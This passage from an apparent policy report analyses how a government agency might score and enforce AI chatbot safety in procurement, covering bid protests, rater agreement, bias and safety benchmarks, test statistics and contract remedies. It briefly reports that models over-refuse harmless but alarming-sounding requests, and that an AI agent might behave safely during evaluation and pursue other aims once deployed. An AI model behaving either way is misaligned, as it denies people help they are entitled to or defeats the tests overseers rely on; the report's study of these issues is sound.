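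The winner can also keep the contract even when a protester proves prejudice. Pillsbury describes a July 2025 case in which the court found prejudicial errors in a Navy award for a maritime surveillance system in Egypt, but refused an injunction because of national security. The protester had argued, among other things, that the Navy's framework for rating past performance was vague and inconsistent. A judge would be less likely to cite national security to refuse an injunction over a chatbot that answers questions about benefits.

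### Attacking A as an untrustworthy developer

B might also argue that A is unfit to hold the contract, perhaps because one of its earlier chatbots gave dangerous advice. This would challenge the agency's finding that A is "responsible" in the procurement sense. GAO seldom reviews such findings because they depend largely on the contracting officer's business judgment.

One of the two exceptions in GAO's rules applies when a protester has evidence that the contracting officer unreasonably ignored relevant information or broke the law. MAG Aerospace relied on it to challenge an order awarded to ManTech. GAO denied the challenge because MAG had not shown that the officer ignored information likely to have "a strong bearing" on ManTech's fitness. B would need to show that the benefits agency had serious evidence about A's earlier chatbot and failed to consider it. Disagreeing with how the agency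 weighed that evidence would not be enough.

The other exception covers specific and objective standards, which lawyers call definitive responsibility criteria. A requirement that "the developer must have had an accredited laboratory red-team at least two of its models since 2024" could qualify, because GAO can check whether the agency had objective evidence of those tests.

If the agency wrote that, B could protest that A had only one such test. If the agency asked only for a trustworthy developer, no fact would settle whether A met the standard, and B would have almost no way to challenge a finding in A's favour. The agency can still compare the developers' safety records under an ordinary evaluation factor, but then it must treat A and B alike and explain its ratings.

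## Can evaluators and tests score AI safety consistently?

The benefits agency has to treat Bidders A and B alike, but protest law does not require that a second panel, given the same two offers, would prefer the same one. Such agreement is much of what consistency means in measurement. A safety score can therefore be lawful and still depend on who sat on the panel or which test the agency ran.

### Equal treatment and repeatable scores

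GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (May 2026), a decision about support services at White Sands Missile Range, illustrates the legal test. The Army credited the winner, Southwest Range Services, with a significant strength for streamlined management. TRAX argued that its own management was leaner. To win on that point, it had to show that the two offers were "substantively indistinguishable" or nearly so. GAO compared the organization charts and found that all of Southwest Range's main departments reported directly to the program manager, while several of TRAX's reported through a deputy. The Army could therefore rate the offers differently.

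GAO did not need to decide whether another panel would have considered one extra layer of management important. ARiA tried to raise the question of agreement among judges in its protest over the Army's prize contest, but GAO dismissed the case without answering that question.

In the chatbot competition, one panel might read both safety frameworks carefully, record its reasons and choose A, while a second panel that gave more weight to testing results would have chosen B. Either award could survive a protest. Conversely, if the agency ran a precise, repeatable accuracy test on B's chatbot alone and marked it down for errors that A's might share, the score would be reliable, but the agency would have treated the bidders unequally.

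### How often people agree

Suppose two evaluators each read 50 passages from the bidders' proposals and decide whether each passage deserves a strength.

| | Second evaluator: strength | Second evaluator: no strength | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator: strength | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| First evaluator: no strength | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

They agree on 35 passages, or 70%. But they would often agree even if they handed out strengths at random. The first evaluator awards a strength half the time and the second 60% of the time, so by chance they would both say yes on 30% of passages and both say no on 20%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the evaluators filled:

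kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.4 is on the border between fair and moderate agreement. A losing bidder would rarely see such a figure, because federal evaluators usually settle their differences in a consensus meeting and the award file contains one agreed rating.

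Grant review resembles proposal scoring, and researchers have studied it more. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 real applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The reviewers showed no agreement about which applications were better. They also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, although they had all received the same scoring instructions. All the applications had eventually won funding, so the set included no hopeless ones that would have been easy to agree on. Evaluators face the same difficulty when a procurement has a few strong finalists.

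People agree more on narrower questions. In *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), raters judged how far AI-written passages leaned towards one side of a political issue, and the two who rated the English passages reached a kappa of 0.60. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a prompt-pair test of the kind the Energy Department now requires, in which a grader decides whether the model helped both political sides equally well. When people did the grading, pairs of them agreed 85% of the time.

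That percentage may overstate how consistently the graders score. If two people each call 90% of the pairs even-handed, they will agree on 82% by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An agency that reports how often its evaluators agreed should also report how often each of them said yes.

Some disagreement comes from the raters' own politics, and training will not necessarily remove it. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues, after recording where each person stood. Ordinary answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval on average from the liberal side, but Grok's did not. So a panel's rating of a model's neutrality could depend on who is on the panel. The gap in approval was much smaller,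 less than five percentage points on average, when the model gave each side one short paragraph and acknowledged reasonable disagreement. This suggests that people who disagree about abortion or gun control can still agree on what a fair answer looks like, at least when the format is that explicit.

### Using AI to score

AI graders are cheaper than people and tend to agree with each other more. On the even-handedness test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% for people. Much of the remaining disagreement concerned Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs as failing. Both graders had the same written instructions, but "even-handed" was vague enough for them to interpret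 it differently.

The choice of grader can decide whether a model passes. Amayuelas and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to AI graders from three developers, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% depending on the grader. If a contract required 90%, the same answers could pass with one grader and fail with another. The three graders agreed on which topics caused the most trouble, so they may be more useful for finding problems than for certifying that a model meets a required score.

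Graders can also agree with one another and still be wrong. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three AI judges, chosen to span the political range observed among models, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91. But when tested on three control answers, one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced, the judges strongly penalized the right-leaning one. They also didn't score the balanced answer as perfectly centred. An agency that relied on their agreement would miss this error, because the judges shared it.

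TRAX suspects that the Army used AI on the proposals themselves. The Army had mistakenly assigned TRAX a weakness for planning to "mirror" the missile range's organization when it took on the existing staff. TRAX said it had used the word once, in a different part of its proposal. GAO considered the error harmless because the official who made the award had not relied on the weakness. The official had cited Southwest Range's strengths to justify choosing it over TRAX, whose price was $29.4 million lower.

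In its lawsuit, TRAX blames the mistake on an AI tool whose output no evaluator checked, according to Washington Technology. The Army says the official who made the award did not use AI. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports TRAX's claim that the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board did. TRAX argues that the official simply adopted the board's findings, so a tool's error could have reached the decision without anyone noticing. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

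The mistake alone is weak evidence that an AI tool wrote the findings, because people misread proposals too. No acquisition rule specifically covers AI in bid evaluation, so TRAX has to rely on the ordinary requirement that an award be rational and explained. If a tool did write the findings, it may well have read every offer the same way, but that would not justify criticizing a bidder for something it never wrote. One lawyer quoted by Federal News Network thinks agencies will have to prove that a person "meaningfully reviewed and stood behind" whatever the AI produced.

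### Tests of political slant

Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of prompts to measure the even-handedness of six models that were current in late 2025. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic designed the test and sells two of the models, but it published the method, and two competitors' models scored slightly higher than its own.

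Other tests give different impressions. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from the testing-software company Promptfoo, placed four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a seven-point political scale and found Claude Opus 4 and Grok closest to neutral. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that OpenAI's own test found GPT-5 less biased than any earlier OpenAI model, a month before Anthropic ranked it fifth of six.

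These results can all be correct. Promptfoo measured which opinions a model endorses, while Anthropic measured whether it helps both sides equally, so a model could lean left on the first test and still do well on the second. Tests also treat refusals differently. Stray and colleagues note that a model that declines to answer shows no slant but is unlikely to win much approval from either side. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. Because OMB's memorandum lets vendors choose their own bias tests, two bidders could each submit an honest result that makes its own model look more neutral than the other's.

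The wording of a test's questions can affect the score more than the choice of model. Researchers have often given models the Political Compass Test, which places people on left-right and libertarian-authoritarian axes. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that rephrasing a prompt could significantly change a model's score. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tried 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other settings on eight models. Most models leaned libertarian-left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all strongly affected their scores.

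Amayuelas and colleagues asked 11 models to argue for a position, argue against it, and write neutrally about the topic, across 14 topics and 16 languages. They measured where the neutral text fell between the model's own two arguments. Differences in prompt wording, with the topic, language and model held constant, accounted for 88% of the variation. Everything related to the choice of model accounted for little more than 1%, and language accounted for about five times as much as the model did. An agency that tests the benefits chatbot only in English would therefore learn little about its slant in Spanish. The method cannot detect a model whose arguments for both sides are tilted the same way, so the results do not prove that models are equally neutral.

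A tighter definition makes neutrality easier to score. *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI reporting of the news, replaces the word "neutrality" with named editorial rules, such as correcting a loaded premise without overcorrecting. Each rule comes with examples, and experts labelled about 300 answers to calibrate the AI judge. The rules cover only American politics, and other experts might have written different ones, but a bidder could read them before building anything.

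### Tests of safety

Safety benchmarks are standard sets of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. Many contain harmful requests and measure how often a model complies. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected answers from 13 open models to the prompts of five well-known benchmarks, then scored every answer with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. The results below are for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, so only the scoring method changes from row to row.

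| Scoring method | What it looks for | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates a usage policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

An agency could accept different percentages if the models always ranked in the same order. The order was mostly stable at the extremes, where one Gemma model stayed among the three safest throughout. In the middle, one model fine-tuned for finance moved nine places depending on the combination of prompts and scoring. Competing bidders are more likely to resemble the middle of such a list, since the agency will usually have excluded anything plainly unsafe.

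Agreement also depended on the type of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation across benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud and deception, but only 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Evaluators can recognize instructions for fraud fairly easily, but they have more trouble deciding whether an explanation of how data breaches happen is helpful or dangerous.

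*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness on a larger scale, across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning ranked models fairly consistently. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety concept often ranked models inconsistently, and for bias and refusal some correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. The researchers caution that the tests aren't necessarily bad, because "bias" may cover several separate qualities.

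Part of their analysis is relevant to the model cards that agencies must now collect. BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, is often the only bias benchmark that commercial developers report. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. A bidder's high BBQ score may therefore be mainly evidence that its model reasons well.

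Desai and colleagues also found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that sound alarming. The benefits chatbot, for example, might refuse to tell a claimant what happens after an accusation of fraud. If the agency scores only refusals, it may pay extra for a less useful product.

AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or changing files, are even harder to rank. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models through four benchmarks. Agreement among the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is no evidence of agreement. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on three agent benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.22. Two of its measures had seemed to trade off when only seven models were included, with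 a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across all 18. A competition with four or five bidders would provide an even smaller sample than those seven models.

An agency's choice of benchmark may therefore decide which bidder wins. The agency still treats bidders equally if it announces the benchmark and applies it to everyone the same way, even if another respectable benchmark would have reversed their ranking.

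### What one test run can prove

Suppose the agency settles on a single test and wants a chatbot that gives wrong advice no more than 2% of the time. It tries 1,000 prompts and counts 15 wrong answers, or 1.5%. Another 1,000 prompts would probably produce a different count. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.9% to 2.5%, so the chatbot could still exceed the limit.

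| Test result | Observed failure rate | Range at 95% confidence | Does it show a rate below 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 100 | 0% | up to about 3% | No |
| 0 failures in 300 | 0% | up to about 1% | Yes |
| 15 failures in 1,000 | 1.5% | about 0.9% to 2.5% | No |
| 48 failures in 3,200 | 1.5% | about 1.1% to 1.98% | Yes, barely |

When a system has no failures in a test, dividing three by the number of prompts gives a good estimate of the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate. A perfect score on 100 prompts is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

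Vendors can also benefit from chance, knowingly or not. A chatbot whose true failure rate is 2.5% has about an 18% chance of making 20 or fewer errors on 1,000 random prompts. A vendor that ran five such tests and submitted the best result would meet the 2% limit about 63% of the time. The agency can guard against this by running the test itself or asking for every result.

These calculations assume that each prompt is an independent sample. Asking 250 questions four times each also produces 1,000 answers, but provides less evidence, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested this kind of reliability. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that are easy for most people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They ran each question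 six times on 18 models and estimated how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than seven points apart on a single try and more than 29 apart when they must be right every time. An evaluator who saw only the single-try scores might call them roughly equal. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. For an agency, the average error rate matters most when a claimant asks a question once or twice, but an automated process that repeats the same step thousands of times needs consistency.

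Scores also depend on the model's settings. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its score in the second column fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. Reasoning costs money, so a vendor has an incentive to win the contract with a model on its highest setting and deliver it on a lower one. A score should therefore be reported with the settings that produced it.

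Even then, a test result may not stay true for long. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the same measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. The score improved, but a buyer would have learned little about the newer model from the older result. Kelly's team ran into this problem too. Before they began their main evaluation, Google withdrew one of the models they had used to write the questions and redirected requests to its replacement.

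Agencies that write their own benchmarks, as GSA's clause allows, will also make mistakes. After removing questions that people found too hard, Kelly and colleagues audited the remaining 251 question families and threw out 115 for faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key. Human checks are also imperfect, since people working alone and without tools got about 9% of the final benchmark's original questions wrong. If the benefits agency's answer key is wrong on 1% of prompts, those errors use up half of the 2% limit before the chatbot makes any of its own.

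More prompts will not help if the chatbot behaves differently during testing. Leading models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and benchmark questions tend to be tidier than real ones. Li and colleagues list the risk that an AI agent might behave safely during evaluation and pursue other aims once in use. Even a model without hidden aims may answer more carefully when a prompt looks like a test. Once the chatbot is running, the agency can mix test questions with real ones and compare the results with those from before the award. During the competition, it has no real traffic to hide test questions in, but it can base them on confused and incomplete past letters from claimants.

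## What can the agency enforce after award?

An agency can nearly always stop using a chatbot that gives harmful answers. Making the vendor pay is harder, because the agency must prove that the vendor broke a promise. The two sides can easily disagree about what a promise to be "safe" or to use "reasonable efforts" requires.

### Where performance disputes go

GAO does not review contract performance because protest law protects the competition, which ends with the award. The agency and the winner resolve disputes over performance under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978.

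The contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, first issues a written decision on a claim by either side. If the agency wants money, its own officer decides whether the vendor owes it, so usually the vendor appeals. The vendor has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals, a tribunal of administrative judges, or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The Federal Circuit hears appeals from both. The vendor normally has to keep performing during the dispute.

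In a dispute over whether the chatbot was safe enough, these tribunals decide independently what the contract required and whether the vendor did it, without deferring to the contracting officer. The agency therefore loses most of the benefit of the doubt it had in a protest over a safety score, where the judge asks only whether the evaluators were reasonable.

Buying through GSA's Schedule further complicates enforcement for the benefits agency. In *Sharp Electronics Corporation v. McHugh* (2013), the Federal Circuit held that GSA's contracting officer decides what a Schedule contract's terms mean, even when the dispute arises under another agency's order. If that rule carries over into the rewritten acquisition regulations, the benefits agency's officer could not decide what "reasonable efforts" means in the GSA AI clause.

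Once the contract is under way, a competitor can protest only if the agency changes it so much that it is buying something materially different from what bidders competed for. The competitor can then argue that the change is a new purchase made without competition. Dropping a 2% error limit a month after award would invite that complaint, but if the contract had only ever asked for a "safe" chatbot, the agency could tolerate far more errors without visibly changing anything.

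### How a tribunal reads an unclear clause

Judges start with the ordinary meaning of the words and read the contract as a whole, so that every part has some effect. Under these rules, a judge could reasonably decide either way on whether the second "must" in GSA's clause, on acknowledging uncertainty, demands more than reasonable efforts. The word suggests an absolute duty, but every current model is sometimes overconfident, and it would be odd to demand perfection in acknowledging uncertainty but only reasonable efforts on accuracy.

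Trade usage, the meaning an industry gives a term, may help interpret a vague requirement. AI developers have no settled meaning for "safe", so a vendor might point to the terms on which the industry sells. The *Master Services Agreement* of Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, makes the customer responsible for evaluating whether an output suits its purpose and disclaims liability if the customer fails to review it. If most AI companies sell on similar terms, a vendor could argue that everyone in the industry expects the customer to do the checking.

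One company's terms, written for its own protection, do not prove a custom. GSA's clause also takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains. The vendor would have to argue that the customer's duty to check is compatible with the vendor's duty of effort. That argument is plausible for a tool that trained caseworkers use, but weak for a chatbot that talks directly to claimants.

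Judges also give weight to how the parties behaved before the dispute. If the vendor reported about ten wrong answers a month for six months and the agency never objected, the agency would struggle to argue that a single wrong answer had always been a breach. An agency that wants to preserve a strict reading of the requirement should object in writing from the start.

If two reasonable readings remain after these steps and the ambiguity is latent, the tribunal reads the clause against whoever drafted it, usually the government. In *Metric Constructors, Inc. v. NASA* (1999), a leading case, NASA thought its builder had to replace all the lamps in a new building just before handover, while the builder thought it had to replace only the defective ones. The Federal Circuit considered evidence of trade practice, found the builder's reading reasonable and the ambiguity latent, and ruled against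 NASA. A contractor that relies on this rule must also show that it had its reading in mind when it set its price, so a vendor should keep notes on how it priced each safety requirement.

The rule does not protect a bidder that noticed, or should have noticed, an obvious problem and said nothing. In *Beacon Construction Company v. United States* (1963), a builder and the government disagreed about whether windows needed weather stripping. The builder lost because the contract documents visibly conflicted and it had not asked about them before bidding. The duty to ask applies even if the contractor's reading was reasonable.

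A vendor that objects to the second "must" in GSA's clause could get the same answer. GSA published the final text in advance and scheduled a webinar for 26 October on the update that would add it to Schedule contracts, so vendors had an obvious opportunity to ask about it. A tribunal might also be reluctant to read the clause against GSA, because GSA issued it as part of its acquisition regulation, and judges may interpret a regulation by looking for the regulator's purpose.

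A judge can read a term against its drafter only if the term has more than one possible meaning. "Free of harmful bias" has at least two, so a vendor that built language filters instead of measuring accuracy across groups could benefit from the rule. A dispute over "safe" would probably depend on the burden of proof instead. The side that has to prove a breach would need to persuade the judge that the number of bad answers was too high.

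The vendor's own proposal may give the agency a more precise promise to enforce, if the agency incorporated it into the contract. Kanzawa, in *Contract Disputes Recap*, draws reminders from three recent decisions about incorporating a contractor's proposed terms and establishing a default termination. Suppose Bidder A's safety framework commits the company to withdrawing any version of the chatbot that gives too many wrong answers, and the agency paid an extra $1.4 million partly because of that framework. If the order does not clearly incorporate the framework, the agency may be unable to enforce the commitment.

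### What an effort clause requires

Courts do not treat a promise of "best efforts" as a guarantee. In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (1979), Falstaff had bought the Ballantine beer brand and promised its best efforts to keep sales high. It then cut back on marketing and let sales collapse. A federal appeals court held that Falstaff did not have to bankrupt itself for Ballantine, but that it had broken its promise by considering only its own profits.

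Courts often see little difference between "reasonable efforts" and "best efforts," though the first sounds weaker. In *Williams Companies v. Energy Transfer Equity* (2017), a dispute over a failed pipeline merger, Delaware's highest court read both "commercially reasonable efforts" and "reasonable best efforts" as requiring all reasonable steps. Neither decision binds a federal board, but both are the kind of authority lawyers would cite to one.

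GSA's clause requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity, but "best efforts" when it selects and oversees subcontractors. Because judges try to give different words different effects, a tribunal could conclude, probably contrary to GSA's intent, that the contractor has to work harder at selecting and overseeing subcontractors than at making its chatbot accurate.

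Under either phrase, the vendor promises to do certain work, and the model's outputs are only evidence of whether the vendor did it. A run of wrong answers may suggest that nobody tested the chatbot properly. The vendor can reply with its test logs, its response to complaints and its reasons for releasing an update. If these show sensible work, the vendor has kept its promise even though the chatbot failed. The agency needs evidence of the vendor's conduct, such as a warning the vendor ignored or a test it skipped, and most of that is in the vendor's files.

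What counts as reasonable also depends on what the vendor controls. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, pointed out that most contractors use or integrate another company's model and cannot guarantee its neutrality. It asked for a "safe harbor" that would excuse a contractor when the developer refuses to cooperate. An integrator can already make a version of that argument under an effort standard, because it can configure the chatbot, test it and press the developer for a fix, but cannot retrain the model. A developer that sells directly to the agency has less of an excuse.

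The final clause also requires contractors to show compliance through attestations from subcontractors and records of their due diligence. A contractor can collect these documents without making the chatbot more accurate, and they would help the contractor in a later dispute.

### Remedies that need a breach, and remedies that do not

The agency's remedies differ greatly in how much they depend on clear wording.

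| Remedy | What the agency has to establish | Need for clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| Termination for default or cause | A breach serious enough to end the contract | High |
| Decommissioning costs | A termination for cause, and reasonable costs up to the cap | High |
| Price reduction | A service that did not meet the contract's requirements | High |
| Termination for convenience | Nothing about the vendor's performance | Low |
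| Suspension under GSA's clause | Nothing about the vendor's performance | Low |
| Declining an option | Nothing about the vendor's performance | Low |

Termination for default (called termination for cause in commercial purchases) is the agency's harshest remedy. The vendor may have to cover the extra cost of a replacement, and it will have the termination on its record when it competes for other contracts. In *Lisbon Contractors, Inc. v. United States* (1987), the Federal Circuit held that the government must prove that a default termination was justified before the contractor has to show that it had an excuse. An agency that terminates because a chatbot was not "safe" therefore has to prove what standard applied and that the vendor didn't meet it. If the agency can't prove both, the tribunal normally converts the termination into one for convenience.

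The government can terminate for convenience when it no longer wants the contract, even if the vendor has complied fully. Under the usual commercial terms, the government pays for the share of the work already done, plus reasonable charges that result from the termination, but not the profit the vendor expected on the remaining work.

An agency can also end only part of a contract, such as a module that advises on appeals. *PART 49* (2025), the acquisition regulation's section on terminations, includes a procedure for adjusting the price afterwards, though commercial purchases mostly follow their own simpler terms. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports that the government proposed new termination rules in 2026, so some details may change.

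An option lets the agency extend the contract, usually by a year, without a new competition. The agency can let the option lapse, and the vendor has no right to the extension. Suspending use of a model is faster, and GSA's clause lets the government do so "at any time", a phrase that leaves little to interpret. The sentence does not mention payment. If the agency pays for each answer, suspension lowers the bill, but if it pays a flat monthly fee, it may still owe the fee during the suspension.

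The standard commercial terms let an agency demand that the vendor redo faulty work, or reduce the price if that is impossible. A price reduction is the more realistic remedy for bad chatbot advice that a claimant has already followed, because redoing the work cannot undo the claimant's actions. The agency still has to show that the service did not conform to the contract, and then put a value on the shortfall.

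Those terms have also long included a warranty that a product is fit for the purpose described in the contract. A plain description such as "tells claimants the correct appeal deadline" may therefore give the agency more to enforce than the word "safe". But the terms generally exclude consequential damages, meaning losses that follow indirectly from a defect, and these might well include the cost of reopening claimants' cases.

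Decommissioning costs are what the agency spends to take a failed system out of service. Under the June draft of GSA's clause, the vendor owed these costs only after receiving notice, failing to fix the problem and being terminated for cause. According to Crowell & Moring, the government also had to disclose enough for the vendor to understand the basis for its decision. Will reports that the final clause still ties liability to a termination for cause and caps it at 25% of the affected order. An agency that ends the contract for convenience therefore cannot recover these costs under the clause.

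The government can sometimes drop a supplier without relying on the contract's safety wording. Under GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026), contracting officers may remove a supplier's products, decline to extend its contracts, or cancel or terminate them if the supplier presents risks that cannot be mitigated. The listed risks include "government interests or geopolitical threats", a phrase barely more precise than "safe". The Defense Department used a supply-chain statute to remove Anthropic, and the federal appeals court in Washington backed the decision on a broad reading of the law. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the department.

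### How far good faith limits the agency

Every federal contract carries an implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, which limits even broad agency powers. In *Metcalf Construction Company v. United States* (2014), the Federal Circuit held that a contractor can prove a breach of this duty without showing that the government intended to harm it. But the duty cannot contradict what the contract expressly allows. A vendor that agreed to suspension "at any time" can't use the duty to restrict suspension to serious safety problems.

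Termination for convenience has a similar limit. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Navy promised one company all of its pest-control work at a base, knowing that it could get some of the work done more cheaply elsewhere, and then used the cheaper source. The court refused to let the Navy excuse this as a termination for convenience. The Federal Circuit later read *Torncello* narrowly in *Krygoski Construction Company v. United States* (1996). It upheld the termination of a demolition contract after the estimated amount of asbestos removal had grown sharply, and confirmed that a contractor has to prove bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion, which is difficult because judges presume that officials act in good faith.

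The implied duty matters most when an agency uses a vague standard as a pretext for a political demand. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries told Will that this could still happen under the final clause. Suppose an agency tests a model for "other factors determined by the Government", refuses to identify them, and suspends the model until the developer changes its answers about a political controversy. The developer would have a respectable argument that the agency had abused its power, especially if emails showed that officials had no real concern about performance. If the agency had instead found that the model gave wrong answers about benefits, the argument would fail.

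Even a vendor that wins its case will probably not get its chatbot switched back on. Boards and the Court of Federal Claims can award money for a breach, but in contract disputes they do not normally order an agency to resume using a product.

### Forty harmful answers on a $9 million order

Suppose Bidder A kept the order, which covers one year at a flat $750,000 a month. In the fourth month, the chatbot gives about 20,000 answers. The agency confirms that 40 were harmful because they stated the wrong appeal deadline, and some claimants lost money as a result.

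| Contract wording | Are 40 harmful answers a breach? | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable efforts" to make the chatbot accurate | Only if A's work was inadequate | Ask for A's records, then try to prove a lack of effort |
| No more than 10 wrong deadlines a month | Yes, unless A can discredit at least 30 of them or show an excuse | Demand a correction, and terminate for cause if A does not fix the problem |
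| A right to suspend use "at any time" | The question does not arise | Switch the chatbot off the same day |

Under "reasonable efforts", the outcome depends on facts that the 40 answers do not show. A probably kept its promise if it paid outside specialists to test the chatbot before launch and corrected the deadlines within two days of the first complaint. It probably broke the promise if it released an update after its own tests showed that the update made the answers less accurate. GSA's clause would also have required A to report that change within seven days. Failing to do so would be a separate breach that is easier to prove, though the agency could recover only for harm that timely notice would have prevented.

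GSA's effort clause covers these 40 answers because they are inaccurate. If they had given the correct deadline in demeaning language, the agency would have a weaker case, because the clause contains no direct promise that the chatbot will be safe.

A numeric limit makes A's diligence irrelevant. The agency would not need to find every wrong answer, only enough to exceed the limit, since any it missed would make the breach worse. The parties could still disagree, for example if the agency had supplied an outdated list of deadlines, but they would be arguing about individual answers that a judge can compare with the benefit rules.

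Even if the agency proves the breach, it may recover little money. Forty answers are 0.2% of the month's total, and 0.2% of the monthly fee is $1,500. To get a price reduction large enough to influence A's behaviour, an agency would need to write a specific credit into the order.

Termination involves larger sums. If the agency ends the order for convenience after four months, it owes A $3 million for the work done, plus reasonable termination charges, and avoids most of the remaining $6 million. If it terminates for cause and the tribunal agrees, it avoids the termination charges and can also seek the extra cost of a replacement. If another vendor charged $6.8 million for the last eight months, that claim would be $800,000. The agency could also claim its actual decommissioning costs, up to $2.25 million (25% of $9 million). If taking the chatbot out of service cost $300,000, it could claim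 no more than $300,000.

If the tribunal finds no breach, A owes neither sum, and the agency pays what it would have paid for a termination for convenience, perhaps after years of litigation. An agency that can rely only on a "reasonable efforts" requirement may sensibly terminate for convenience from the start, or offer to do so if A agrees to a discount.

The GSA clause therefore protects the next claimant better than it protects the agency's budget. The agency can stop the harmful answers without proving anything about A, but it will probably bear the cost of the first 40 unless it can find fault with A's work. A still has a reason to be careful, because vendors don't want to lose an order or a renewal. But any dissatisfied commercial customer could apply roughly the same pressure, and it is weaker when the agency has no other chatbot ready and can't easily do without this one.

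## When does a broken AI safety promise become fraud?

A vendor that breaks an AI safety promise normally owes only what contract law provides, which might be $1,500 for Bidder A's 40 wrong deadlines. But if Bidder A misled the agency about the chatbot to get paid, it could owe millions under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. A vendor violates the Act only if it says something false or leaves out something important, so poor performance alone is not enough. A vague promise makes few specific claims that could be false.

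### Triple damages and private lawsuits

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after contractors had billed the government for worthless or nonexistent goods during the Civil War. It now covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or causes someone else to submit one. A developer that gives an integrator false test results could therefore be liable for the integrator's invoices, even if it has no contract with the government.

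The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, the leading modern case on the Act, the U.S. Supreme Court (2016) gave the penalty as up to $10,000 before inflation adjustments. Each invoice is a claim. A bills the benefits agency once a month, so penalties would add little to its liability. But a developer that billed 50 agencies every month would submit 600 claims a year, and at $10,000 each, the penalties alone could reach $6 million.

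Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. In three 2025 cybersecurity settlements, whistleblowers received between 18% and 23% of the recovery. They included a former director of engineering at Raytheon and two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team. In a case about a chatbot, the most likely whistleblower is an engineer who has seen the test logs, which an agency may struggle to get in an ordinary contract dispute.

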